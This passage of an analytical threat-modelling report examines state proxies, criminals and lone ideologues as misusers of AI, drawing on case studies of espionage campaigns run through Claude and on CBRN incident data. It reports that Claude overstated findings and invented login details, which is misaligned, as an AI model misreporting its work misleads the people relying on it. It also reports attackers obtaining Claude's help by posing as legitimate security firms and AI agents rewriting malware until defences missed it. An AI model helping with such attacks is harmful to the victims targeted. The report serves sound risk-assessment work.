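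The absence of new methods is little reassurance, because ten times as many attempts raise expected harm as much as a tenfold rise in the chance of success, if the other factors in the formula stay the same. Nearly everything the NCSC saw would have failed against an organisation with good basic security, but many organisations have never had it. Some escaped attack because it wasn't worth a person's time, like the bakery that brought in less than it cost to attack. Anthropic writes that AI is making such targets worthwhile. If so, small firms, schools and clinics should make up a growing share of victims, which insurers and regulators could check.

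We don't yet know whether criminals are earning more, because Coveware's latest payment figures cover a quarter that ended in September, just as the NCSC's "marked rise" was beginning. If ransom payments rise along with the number of attacks from October onwards, AI will have eased a real limit on the business. If payments stay flat, criminals will have used AI to do much more damage for roughly the same money.

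## State hackers, proxies and protected criminals

Some attackers don't depend on victims' payments, as ransomware gangs do, because a government pays them. Others can keep robbing foreigners for years because a government chooses not to arrest them. If AI developers' policies cover these attackers at all, it is mostly with phrases like "well-resourced state actors". But many people who hack for governments aren't government staff, and some have modest resources and skill.

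### Directed, supported or tolerated

A *state proxy* is a non-state attacker whom a government directs, pays, supports or knowingly tolerates. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), the standard book on the subject, sorts these relationships into three kinds, without sharp boundaries between them.

- In *delegation*, the government gives the proxy tasks and keeps effective control over it, usually through a contract.
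- In *orchestration*, the government gives money, tools or intelligence to people who already share its aims, but controls them only loosely.
- In *sanctioning*, the government gives no help but knows about the attacks, benefits from them and lets them continue. The word here means "permitting" and has nothing to do with economic sanctions, so "tolerance" is clearer.

A state's relationship with hackers can change. Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, summarises Maurer's account of how Iran began in 2012 to coordinate and fund students who had previously hacked on their own. China tolerated patriotic hackers in the 1990s, later supported them, and then hired companies.

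An intelligence officer who hacks on duty is part of the state, not a proxy. A contractor is a proxy even if he cares only about his salary. A patriotic volunteer becomes one when his government helps him or knowingly lets him carry on. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital, a pro-Russian youth movement flooded Estonian websites with traffic, and people lost access to newspapers, bank accounts and government services. According to *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), the Russian government consciously overlooked the attack, which makes this a case of tolerance.

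A criminal whom nobody arrests is the hardest to classify. The police may not know who he is, may have too few detectives, or may have decided that he is useful. He is a proxy only in the last case, but all three cases look the same to a victim abroad.

### i-Soon and the price of a mailbox

The best record of delegation comes from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company whose internal files appeared on GitHub on 16 February 2024. The Record reports that two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak. This is good evidence that the files are genuine.

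*Same Same, but Different* (Bernsen, 2024) describes a company of about 100 people whose chief executive put its 2021 revenue at 70 million yuan ($9.7 million). Its customers included a branch of the Chinese army in Hubei and the Haikou police, which contracted it to deliver the contents of victims' mailboxes regularly. These written government requests are unusually direct evidence of sponsorship.

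In March 2025, American prosecutors announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers (US Department of Justice, *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*). The indictment alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries and charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into. The alleged victims include the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, two New York newspapers and a religious organisation. No court has tested these allegations, and all ten defendants were at large when the charges became public.

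These sums are modest by the standards of cybercrime. Dark Reading quotes the researcher Dakota Cary on a $55,000 contract rate for hacking Vietnam's economics ministry, slightly less than the median ransom that Chainalysis traced in 2025. Cary takes the low price as a sign that many companies compete for this work. In leaked chats described in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024), the founders repeatedly discuss flagging sales and the need for more contracts.

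Hackers working for the Chinese state are not always an elite. i-Soon, for example, was not especially skilled. In 2022 one of its engineers wrote that only four or five people in their department could break into systems, and the company relied partly on software flaws it got from other firms.

The bureaus wanted intelligence and i-Soon wanted revenue, so neither "spy" nor "criminal seeking profit" describes the whole arrangement. The government's interests explain who the victims were, though the company's finances help explain why there were so many. According to the indictment, i-Soon sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. The Record reports that the company offered stolen material to bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. A company that hacks without a buyer can respond to cheaper attacks much as a ransomware gang would. If AI halves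 the cost of getting into a mailbox, the company can afford to steal mail that no bureau has asked for yet.

### Russian gangs and North Korean bank robbers

Russia is Maurer's main example of tolerance. Mannan cites the cybercrime writer Misha Glenny, whom Maurer quotes, as saying that Russian security officials know perfectly well what the country's criminals are doing and don't mind if the victims are abroad. This arrangement requires almost nothing of the government and gives it a pool of skilled people who owe it a favour.

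The American sanctions papers on Evil Corp, a gang that began with bank theft and moved into ransomware, describe how a state can use criminals it tolerates. In December 2019 the US Treasury blamed the gang's Dridex malware for more than $100 million in thefts. It also stated that the gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets, had been working for Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) as of 2017, and that his tasks included obtaining confidential documents by hacking. In October 2024 the Treasury added that his father-in-law, a former FSB officer, had used his influence to protect the gang after the first round of sanctions. Sanctions papers give a government's conclusions but little of its evidence. If these conclusions are right, the gang was spying for the Russian state while the state tolerated its thefts, and an investigator who found Evil Corp's software in a network couldn't tell from that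 alone whether the gang was there to steal money or to spy.

The leaked messages of the ransomware group Conti are less polished and in some ways more convincing, because its members weren't writing for the public. In 2021 some of them discussed material taken from a person connected with the investigative outlet Bellingcat, and mentioned the FSB and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The exchange suggests occasional contact with the security services, but not that anyone in government ran the gang, whose main business remained extortion.

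North Korea uses hackers to raise money for the state. In February 2016, hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, after watching its systems for months, and got away with $81 million. In 2018 American prosecutors charged one of them, Park Jin Hyok, and described his employer, Chosun Expo, as a front for the North Korean government. According to Mannan's account of the complaint, a manager supervised the staff while a separate political attaché monitored them, and the company also did ordinary programming work for paying customers. Mannan treats Chosun Expo as a proxy, but with that much supervision, its staff could equally count as the state's own hackers.

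The sums stolen have grown since then. American investigators also blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, nearly twice the total ransomware payments that Chainalysis traced that year. State hackers can therefore be motivated by money, as criminals are, and a threat model that considers states only as spies and saboteurs would leave out some of the largest thefts on record.

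### Three espionage campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic has since described three espionage operations that, unlike the cases above, depended on AI. The evidence about who was behind them varies a good deal.

The best known is GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with freely available security tools, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its work.

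Anthropic could see all of that in its own records, but it had to infer that a state sponsored the group. It assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but didn't explain why in its full report. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he couldn't disclose.

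These clues are reasonable grounds for suspecting an office in China that serves the government, but they don't show who runs it. Employees of a contractor like i-Soon would probably keep the same hours and pursue the same targets as the ministry's own officers, so the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the government delegated the work or did it directly.

Outsiders had other doubts. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, reports on intrusions usually include technical traces that other defenders can look for in their own networks. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report had none, and Klein replied that the company was sharing them privately. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice, and suggested that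 the hackers wanted to be seen. That is possible, but a contractor with a deadline might have used the best tool it could get. By September 2026 Anthropic was calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", a weaker wording that fits the published evidence better. It did not say whether its view had changed.

Anthropic has firmer support for its account of GTG-20006, a Russian operation described in its September 2026 report. The group attacked more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering stolen software from a drone's vision system. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rewrote it until the products no longer did. The group also broke into at least three companies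 that run hotel Wi-Fi, to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

Microsoft (2026) also investigated the hotel attacks and attributes them to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, despite some similarities to the methods of another group, Forest Blizzard. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Warns Russian Hackers Use Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Credentials*, the American and British governments link Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Three judgements connect the Claude accounts to the Russian state: that GTG-20006 carried out the hotel attacks, that the attackers belonged to Midnight Blizzard, and that Midnight Blizzard is part of Russian intelligence. Each is plausible, but the connection depends on all three being correct. The two companies' conclusions aren't fully independent, because Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting". Anthropic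 directly observed only a Russian speaker who called himself "JackPoterz", along with his tools and targets.

State sponsorship is least certain for GTG-10007. Anthropic traced this group to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Its AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public material such as American military contracts and foreign defence reporting, and an automated system summarised it in the style of intelligence reports.

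Anthropic calls this an espionage operation and writes that the collection matched "state intelligence priorities", but it doesn't identify a sponsor, a contract or a payment. The QiAnXin job interview suggests a possible link to the state, because Bernsen found that the company appeared to pass government work to i-Soon as a subcontractor, but it doesn't show that the group had a client. Anthropic also reports that the group's hands-on work was exclusively against victims in China, which points away from an ordinary foreign intelligence team. The group did take citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, but that theft was presumably automated. The break-ins in China could have been police work, practice or plain theft.

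The i-Soon records make another explanation plausible. The students may have been collecting software flaws and stolen data without being commissioned by the state, hoping to sell them or get hired. China's hacking companies recruit through student competitions, and there is at least one precedent. Tan Dailin was a university student in Sichuan when he attacked US Defense Department websites in 2006, and in 2020 American prosecutors named him in a case about a hacking group with ties to Chinese government agencies.

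Press coverage has given the students a larger role than the evidence supports. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes "two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated exploit foundry". Anthropic wrote only that two of the operators were undergraduates, and didn't say how many others there were or what experience they had.

### Undergraduates with a state's targets

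Threat models often contrast a low-skilled attacker acting alone with a well-resourced state. The table compares the cases above with each of these types separately.

| Attacker | Who it resembles by skill and means | Who it resembles by targets |
|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | a mid-sized firm with few able intruders | a state |
| Bangladesh Bank thieves | a patient, supervised state team | criminals |
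| GTG-1002 | a competent team with ordinary tools | a state |
| GTG-20006 | a well-equipped intelligence service | a state |
| GTG-10007 | partly undergraduates | a state abroad, unclear at home |

Only GTG-20006 fits clearly on one side of the division. The Changsha students fit it least well. Their training matches that of the talented undergraduate in Magic's policy, though their budget is unknown, but their foreign targets put them with the state actors Google describes. A developer that asked only whether its model helps undergraduates would have tested for people like them, but might have expected them to commit different crimes.

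Using targets as evidence in this way is somewhat circular, because investigators partly infer sponsorship from whom a group attacks. These cases therefore can't prove that sponsored groups choose such targets. The i-Soon contracts are more useful because they show what the customers asked for.

The simple contrast between major states and other attackers used to have better support. Maurer argued that major states stood apart in their resources and their access to certain technologies. His example was an American government hacking centre that had some 600 staff and operated day and night. A few people can now have AI agents work while they sleep, as the Changsha group did. Such a group isn't equal to 600 specialists, but round-the-clock work no longer implies a large staff. Anthropic concludes that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

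Maurer had already argued that, beyond a minimum level of skill, intent mainly determines whether an attacker causes harm. More skill mostly makes attackers stealthier, more precise and better at staying inside a network. This helps a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years, but matters much less to an attacker who wants to wipe its computers immediately. Maurer conceded that attacks on industrial equipment are harder because the attacker has to understand the machinery.

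It would be better to ask what attackers can do for themselves and what a government does for them than to class them as either state or criminal. RAND's five levels of attacker cover much of the first question but little of the second, since i-Soon and a criminal firm of the same size and skill would probably get similar scores.

### What a sponsor changes

A sponsor can make some otherwise unprofitable attacks worth doing. Suppose a small newspaper run by exiles has a mailbox that takes $8,000 of work to attack, with a 20% chance of success. An extortionist who got in would have a 20% chance of collecting $10,000, so he would lose an average of $7,600 per attempt. A contractor whose government pays $50,000 for access to the mailbox would make an average of $2,000 per attempt. An intelligence service may not need to make money. If it tries ten times, for $80,000, and each attempt has an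 independent 20% chance, it has an 89% chance of getting in at least once. A model that succeeds one time in five may therefore seem too unreliable to a freelancer but still be good enough for a patient employer. The argument that most vulnerable people escape attack because they aren't worth robbing doesn't apply to this newspaper.

Protection from arrest weakens safeguards that work by identifying people. A fraudster in London may avoid a service that checks passports because the records could be used to convict him. Someone in Chengdu who works for the police has less to fear from an American indictment, because he can avoid arrest by not travelling abroad. Indictments still have some effect. Bernsen found that a researcher from Chengdu 404, a company named in the 2020 case, later sent a résumé to i-Soon, and concludes that publicity can push staff from one hacking company to another.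 Publicity can also advertise the company.

A sponsor may also supply tools. According to i-Soon's founders, China's police ministry obtained the flaws that contestants demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition, and passed them to provincial police. Bernsen concludes that the ministry also gives private companies flaws that need further development. A group with such a supply gets less uplift from an AI that finds flaws than an isolated criminal would. It may also have access to private models without safeguards, which is partly why GTG-1002's use of Claude puzzled Saade. But GTG-20006 used Claude too, so the alternatives both groups had in 2025 and 2026 were probably less capable or less convenient for some of the work. An uplift test for sponsored attackers should therefore compare the model with the best tools a sponsor could provide, because a comparison with a search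 engine would exaggerate the gain.

Sponsorship can also restrain attackers. A state has relations with other countries to protect, and may not want an attack to start a war or kill a patient in a foreign hospital. How much this restrains attackers depends on how closely the state controls them. The United States screens its hacking contractors, and some of them work in the same buildings as the officials who supervise them. Russia, as Glenny describes it, asks its criminals only to keep their fraud abroad. Hackers under looser control are less predictable. Maurer notes that Iranian hackers who were boasting about defacing websites between 2010 and 2012 were trying to get into the control system of an American dam three years later.

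A patron can also remove the restraint. Maurer coined the term "blitz orchestration" for Russia's rapid mobilisation of hackers during its 2008 war with Georgia. The number of attackers in the expected-harm formula can therefore jump within days for political reasons, with no change in AI capabilities. A base rate from peaceful years would poorly predict the number of attackers in the next war, and a developer can't find out when that war will start by testing its model.

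### Acting on behaviour alone

A developer might reply that it doesn't need to know who sponsors an attacker, because it should stop anyone who uses its model to steal passwords from a foreign ministry. Anthropic banned the Changsha group's accounts without naming a sponsor. Waiting for proof of sponsorship would have been a bad policy with GTG-1002 too, because a year later there was still little public evidence of it.

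Behaviour can also reveal things that a profile would miss. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although the 30 attack techniques it used were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts in their study. It stood out because it had built a system around Claude that linked the steps together with little human help. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect that pattern, which would work equally well whoever the attacker was and whatever their motive.

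The objection is right about blocking and banning, but it is weaker where the behaviour is ambiguous. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, makes many of the same requests as a spy, and the GTG-1002 operators got Claude's help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic therefore routes some of this work through a verification programme for defenders, which requires it to decide who the customer is. A state contractor might pass such a check honestly. The FBI describes Chinese agencies giving hacking tasks to companies that advertise legitimate cybersecurity services, so the contractor's business licence, website and ordinary clients could all be real. A developer that wants to refuse such a customer before it does anything wrong needs evidence about whom the customer works for.

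Knowing the likely sponsor also helps a developer predict what will happen after a ban. A thief may switch to a victim or model that is less trouble. A contractor may lose a fee and move on to another target, but the agency that hired it can hire someone else to go after the first. If a foreign intelligence service has wanted a ministry's email for years, the developer should expect the same attack to return through new accounts, so it should warn the ministry as well as close the old accounts.

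## Ideologically motivated lone attackers and why they are rare

Contractors, spies and extortionists all expect somebody to pay them. The lone incel whom Gupta and colleagues invented for their biology test has no such hope. To count as an attacker of his kind, a person has to pass three tests:

- He acts alone, or in a very small cell that no organisation directs.
- He acts for a cause, such as a religion, a political movement or hatred of some group, and not for money or a private grudge.
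- He seeks mass harm, which here means trying to kill or seriously injure dozens of people, whether or not he manages it.

Few well-known cases pass all three. Most of the cases in the table come from two surveys. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998), Carus collected illicit uses of biological agents since 1900, and he updated the list through 2000. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), an article for CTC Sentinel by the journalist Peter Bergen, reviews terrorists' later attempts and some earlier ones. The hacktivist in the last row comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

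| Case | Alone? | For a cause? | Sought mass harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.I.S.E., Chicago, 1970s | nearly: two founders and a group around them | yes, a fresh start for mankind | yes, the death of most people on earth |
| Rajneeshees, Oregon, 1984 | no, a religious commune | yes, control of a local election | no, they wanted voters too ill to vote |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990s | no, a cult with tens of thousands of followers | yes, an apocalyptic religion | yes |
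| Bruce Ivins, United States, 2001 | yes, according to the FBI | doubtful | doubtful |
| Ricin plotters, 2003 to 2025 | some of them | yes | unclear |
| Omar Mateen, Orlando, 2016 | yes | yes, the Islamic State's | yes, with guns |
| GTG-50029, Europe, 2026 | yes | yes, opposition to a political movement | no |

Ivins was a biological weapons researcher for the US government, and his anthrax letters killed five people. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", but a man in his job could easily have written them to mislead investigators. Mailing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress would also be an odd choice for someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

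Bergen links one ricin plotter, in Britain in 2003, to al-Qaeda, and another, a doctor arrested in Gujarat in 2025, to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Neither used the poison, nor did a third plotter, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne. Among the biological cases, R.I.S.E. comes closest to passing all three tests, but police arrested its leaders before they could spread any pathogens.

Omar Mateen, who shot 49 people dead in a nightclub and had no training from any terrorist group, is a clear example of a lone ideologue who wanted many deaths. Hardly any such attackers have used a weapon more advanced than a gun, a bomb or a truck.

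### What the databases count

Biological attacks make up about 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks, according to an estimate cited in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. The number of cases in such an estimate depends heavily on what the compilers include.

The Global Terrorism Database lists completed and attempted attacks of every kind. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the POICN database (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors), which covers only ideologically motivated events but also includes plots that never became attacks. START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research centre, has since extended and reorganised the database, as *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes.

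| Source | Period | What it counts | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | terrorist attacks with biological agents | 33 | 9 |
| Carus | 1900–2000 | confirmed terrorist cases with biological agents, including hoaxes and mere interest | 27 | none confirmed |
| Binder and Ackerman | 1990–2017 | ideological CBRN attacks and plots | 517 | not given |
| Binder | 1990–2024 | the same, after the update | 593, including 28 biological attacks or attempts | at least 546, mostly from chemicals |

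Even the short lists of bioterrorists include cases that barely fit the term. Thirteen of Carus's 27 terrorist cases were only threats or hoaxes. Five groups used an agent or tried to, including the Polish resistance in the Second World War and Kenya's Mau Mau, who apparently poisoned cattle. Only the Rajneeshees are known to have made anybody ill. They contaminated restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell sick but nobody died.

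*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates that there are between 0.35 and 3.5 biological crimes and terrorist incidents a year. It also cites a risk analysis that found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone.

None of these totals covers only people who acted alone. Binder attributes 14.2% of the 593 events (about 84) to individuals and 64.4% to formal groups. At least 43% of the actual attacks took place amid an insurgency, a very different setting from that of a lone attacker.

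A companion database is more useful because it lists people instead of events. It covers 541 identified people who used or pursued chemical, biological or radiological weapons between 1932 and 2024, 184 of whom acted alone. Of these, 136 had criminal motives such as revenge or money, and the motives of another 21 are unknown. That leaves 27 with a recorded ideological cause in over ninety years, including 12 on the far right and 11 Islamists. The true number must be higher, since the database omits anyone whom investigators never identified. It also leans towards the United States, where court records are easy to get.

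Twelve people in this database each killed five or more victims on their own, for a total of 203 deaths. Binder classes all twelve as criminals, and only one, presumably Ivins, is known to have had an advanced education. If so, Binder counts the deadliest act of bioterrorism in the risk analysis as an ordinary crime, and there are almost no recorded cases of lone ideologues killing with pathogens.

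Threat models built around a fanatic fit the twelve poorly, because a developer who looked only for an ideology would have missed all of them. However, the database consists mainly of chemical cases, so many of their victims probably died from ordinary poisons. Binder also finds that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders.

No comparable count seems to exist for destructive cyberattacks by lone ideologues. One would be hard to compile because hackers hide their names, one person can pose as a whole movement, and a government's hackers can pose as volunteers. No lone hacktivist has been publicly confirmed to have killed large numbers of people through a computer network, but without a list of attempts, nobody can tell whether that is because few have tried or because those who tried failed.

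### Five explanations and what they predict

People who study terrorism have offered at least five explanations for the near-absence of such attacks. They lead to quite different expectations about AI.

| Explanation | What to expect if AI supplies the missing skill |
|---|---|
| Few people want mass death | hardly any more attempts |
| Those who want it lack the skill | many more attempts, and more successes |
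| Guns and vehicles are easier | little change, except among people who want more deaths than a gun can cause |
| Hands-on skill and organisation are hard to acquire | more and better plans, most of which still fail in the laboratory |
| Police stop the plots | more plots, with the number of successes depending on whether AI helps to expose or to hide them |

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy". Even terrorists usually stop well short of mass death. Brian Jenkins of RAND argued in 1985, in a passage Carus quotes, that "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." The Rajneeshees fit this pattern quite well. They considered the bacterium that causes typhoid but chose a milder one, although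 Carus thinks they did so because they feared attracting attention rather than out of conscience.

But Jenkins was writing before Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombing and 11 September. Only a small minority of people want to kill many others, but they have carried out many shootings and bombings. A lack of intent to kill can't explain why these attackers didn't use pathogens.

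Transformer attributes the rarity of these attackers to a lack of skill, since people with the motive rarely also have the biological expertise. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of the if-then commitments in frontier safety policies, likewise argues that very few people both want to use biological weapons and could make them. If he is right, the main danger from AI is that it gives motivated people an ability they have always lacked.

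Carus offers some support for this. In 36 of his confirmed criminal and terrorist cases, the perpetrators had no scientific or medical training. They got hold of an agent in at most six of these cases and used one only once, when a prisoner injected a guard with HIV-infected blood. Many of the perpetrators may only have been making threats, so the numbers don't show that untrained people tried hard and failed.

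Aum is the main counterexample, since it had the motive, the scientists and a lot of money. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports that it still failed in ten attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. Its sarin attack on the subway killed 13 people.

Lone attackers have killed more people with much less. Besides Mateen, Bergen cites an Islamic State supporter who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 and killed 14. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that pathogens are bad weapons because an attacker can't time or aim them, and can't vaccinate his own side without giving himself away.

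Binder's data on abandoned plots show people making this comparison. Perpetrators are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, 12 of which led to plots with conventional weapons. One British couple switched from ricin to a bomb. But plotters don't always move to the simpler weapon. In 2017, a cell in Sydney dropped a chemical attack, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals.

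This explanation works best for attackers with limited aims. Someone who wants to kill a few dozen people can do it with a rifle and gains nothing by using a pathogen. R.I.S.E. wanted to kill nearly everyone, which a rifle can't do, so a disease that nobody can control had an obvious appeal. AI could therefore matter a great deal to another group with R.I.S.E.'s aims, even if it makes no difference to attackers who would use guns.

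Hands-on skill is a separate obstacle from knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of state weapons programmes and Aum, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people learn this work largely from colleagues at the bench, and that secrecy and poor management keep them from doing so. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet the mustard gas it made was weak. A loner avoids the problems of managing others but has no colleagues to learn from. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks whether an angry loner with a high school education could turn even complete data into a working weapon, and plainly doubts it. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models supports the same conclusion. If this barrier falls, it will be because a model can guide people through problems as they work.

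People can easily underrate the police explanation, because plots stopped early rarely become famous. Of Binder's 593 events, 309 never reached the attack stage. The perpetrators abandoned some of these, but investigators stopped many others. Still, police and intelligence agencies have missed some of the worst cases. Police learned about the Rajneeshees' laboratory only when the commune collapsed, and Carus writes that American intelligence ignored Aum altogether.

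Police get fewer tips about a lone attacker because he has no accomplices to inform on him. AI could remove another source of tips if it answers questions he would otherwise have asked a chemist or a supplier. A company that runs a model can keep a record of what he asked, but if he runs a model on his own computer, no one else has that record.

All five explanations are probably partly true, but the record gives some reason to doubt that a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. The internet has made scientific teaching far easier to find since 1990, yet ideological CBRN events have become less frequent since about 2000. The last year with more than ten was 2017. Nobody in Binder's data has attempted a biological attack with anything other than a toxin since 2011. If many willing people had been waiting for better information, we should have seen more attempts by now.

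This is only a rough test, because governments also spent much more on counterterrorism after 2001, and a search engine is a poor teaching tool compared with today's models.

### Bergen's history and Bergen's forecast

In a review, Bergen documents 25 years of exaggeration and then predicts that AI will probably change the record. The evidence for the exaggeration is much stronger than the evidence for the prediction, so the two should be considered separately.

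After the attacks of 11 September, senior American officials became convinced that terrorists would soon have weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. The anthrax letters seemed to confirm the fear, until the FBI traced them to an American government scientist. The United States invaded Iraq partly to keep such weapons from al-Qaeda, but Bergen observes that the war brought officials of the former regime together with a branch of al-Qaeda that did use chemicals. Between late 2006 and mid-2007, that branch set off a series of chlorine bombs. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's work against the bombers, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not.

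Bergen concludes that the barriers used to be too high for terrorists, but he expects AI and synthetic biology to lower them, partly because terrorists are often well educated. In 2006 he and Swati Pandey looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the 2005 London bombings. More than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. Every mastermind had a degree. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog later studied 335 extremists of various ideologies and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university.

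These figures are evidence against the idea that terrorists are ignorant, but they give little support to the forecast. Pandey and Bergen chose attacks that had succeeded on a large scale, which would favour competent people. Engineers may also know a lot about explosives without knowing how to grow bacteria. And terrorists were just as educated during the decades when, by Bergen's own account, their unconventional weapons kept failing.

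In Binder's database of individuals, 105 of the 148 people whose education is known had at least some higher education, most commonly in medicine or pharmacology. That share probably overstates how educated the whole group was, because education is unknown for the other 393 people, and a reporter is more likely to mention that a poisoner was a doctor than that he left school at sixteen.

Bergen's newer evidence concerns what AI can do. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. These weren't human pathogens, and experts did the work in a specialist laboratory. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information that wasn't publicly available, and a third of the models gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. This is a serious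 finding about safeguards, but it doesn't measure uplift because nobody tried to carry out the advice.

He also argues that this alarm differs from the one before the Iraq war because it comes from the leaders of AI companies rather than politicians. This is a fair point about the technology, which those executives know better than anyone, but they have no special knowledge of how many people want to cause a pandemic. They also have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, although a warning that invites regulation isn't an obvious way to sell them.

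Similar forecasts have a mixed history. In April 1998, Clinton administration officials reportedly told a Senate committee that a biological attack was highly likely within ten years. They were right, as the anthrax letters were sent three and a half years later. Carus also expected terrorists to become increasingly capable of causing massive casualties with biological agents, but none has done so in the quarter century since.

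None of this refutes Bergen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Anyone who estimated the danger of hijacked airliners from the record up to 2000 would have made this mistake. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team should write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters should separately estimate how likely and how costly each one is. They intend the underwriters' estimates to restrain pessimists as well as optimists, since a vivid story can seem more probable than it is.

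Bergen expects terrorists to be able to create pathogens, but his forecast also needs an estimate of how many would try, which he doesn't give. His own examples of shootings and truck attacks suggest that most would see no reason to try.

### What extremists have done with AI

The best evidence in Bergen's review on how terrorists actually use AI comes from Nigeria. For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram. They described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and said that members of the Islamic State had come to train them in person. Nothing they described involved weapons of mass destruction.

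This is a real change from using AI to translate propaganda. But these fighters belonged to an organisation that had teachers and pupils and was already at war, so their use of AI doesn't show that an isolated person could do the same. They asked it for help with bombs. If other terrorists behave the same way, AI could cause many more deaths through familiar weapons before it causes any through new ones, and a developer who tested its models only for help with pathogens wouldn't notice.

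Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals in the scale and sophistication of their AI use. Most of the activity Neves describes is far removed from mass murder. Islamic State supporters have asked one another for advice about chatbots without safeguards, and adherents of the "sovereign citizen" movement share ChatGPT subscriptions and promote a chatbot that gives bogus legal advice.

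However, the gap may be closing. Some people belong both to cybercrime groups and to the "Com", a loose online network whose members engage in sexual extortion, harassment and sometimes violence. Neves found sellers in these circles advertising AI tools for exposing people's personal details and for controlling malware on victims' computers. Advertisements are weak evidence of use, as the criminal forums showed, and the sellers may be exaggerating. Still, a lone attacker can buy some of what he can't do himself.

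It is also hard to separate ideological from private motives in the Com. Researchers call some of its members "nihilistic violent extremists", because they seem to value harm for its own sake. Neves reports that at least 5,040 people or organisations have suffered harm in cases linked to the network over the past five years, mostly through acts that would not meet a policy's definition of catastrophe.

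### One hacktivist, 42 targets

In spring 2026, Anthropic found a French-speaking hacktivist, whom it calls GTG-50029, using Claude against European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The campaign lasted a month, used only stolen AI access, and breached at least 14 of its 42 targets.

The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages from another victim. Other stolen files covered party donors and students, some of them children. The hacktivist then combined this material with older leaks into a search engine with tens of millions of rows and put it on the dark web. Anyone could search a name to see whether that person was connected to the political movement the hacktivist opposed.

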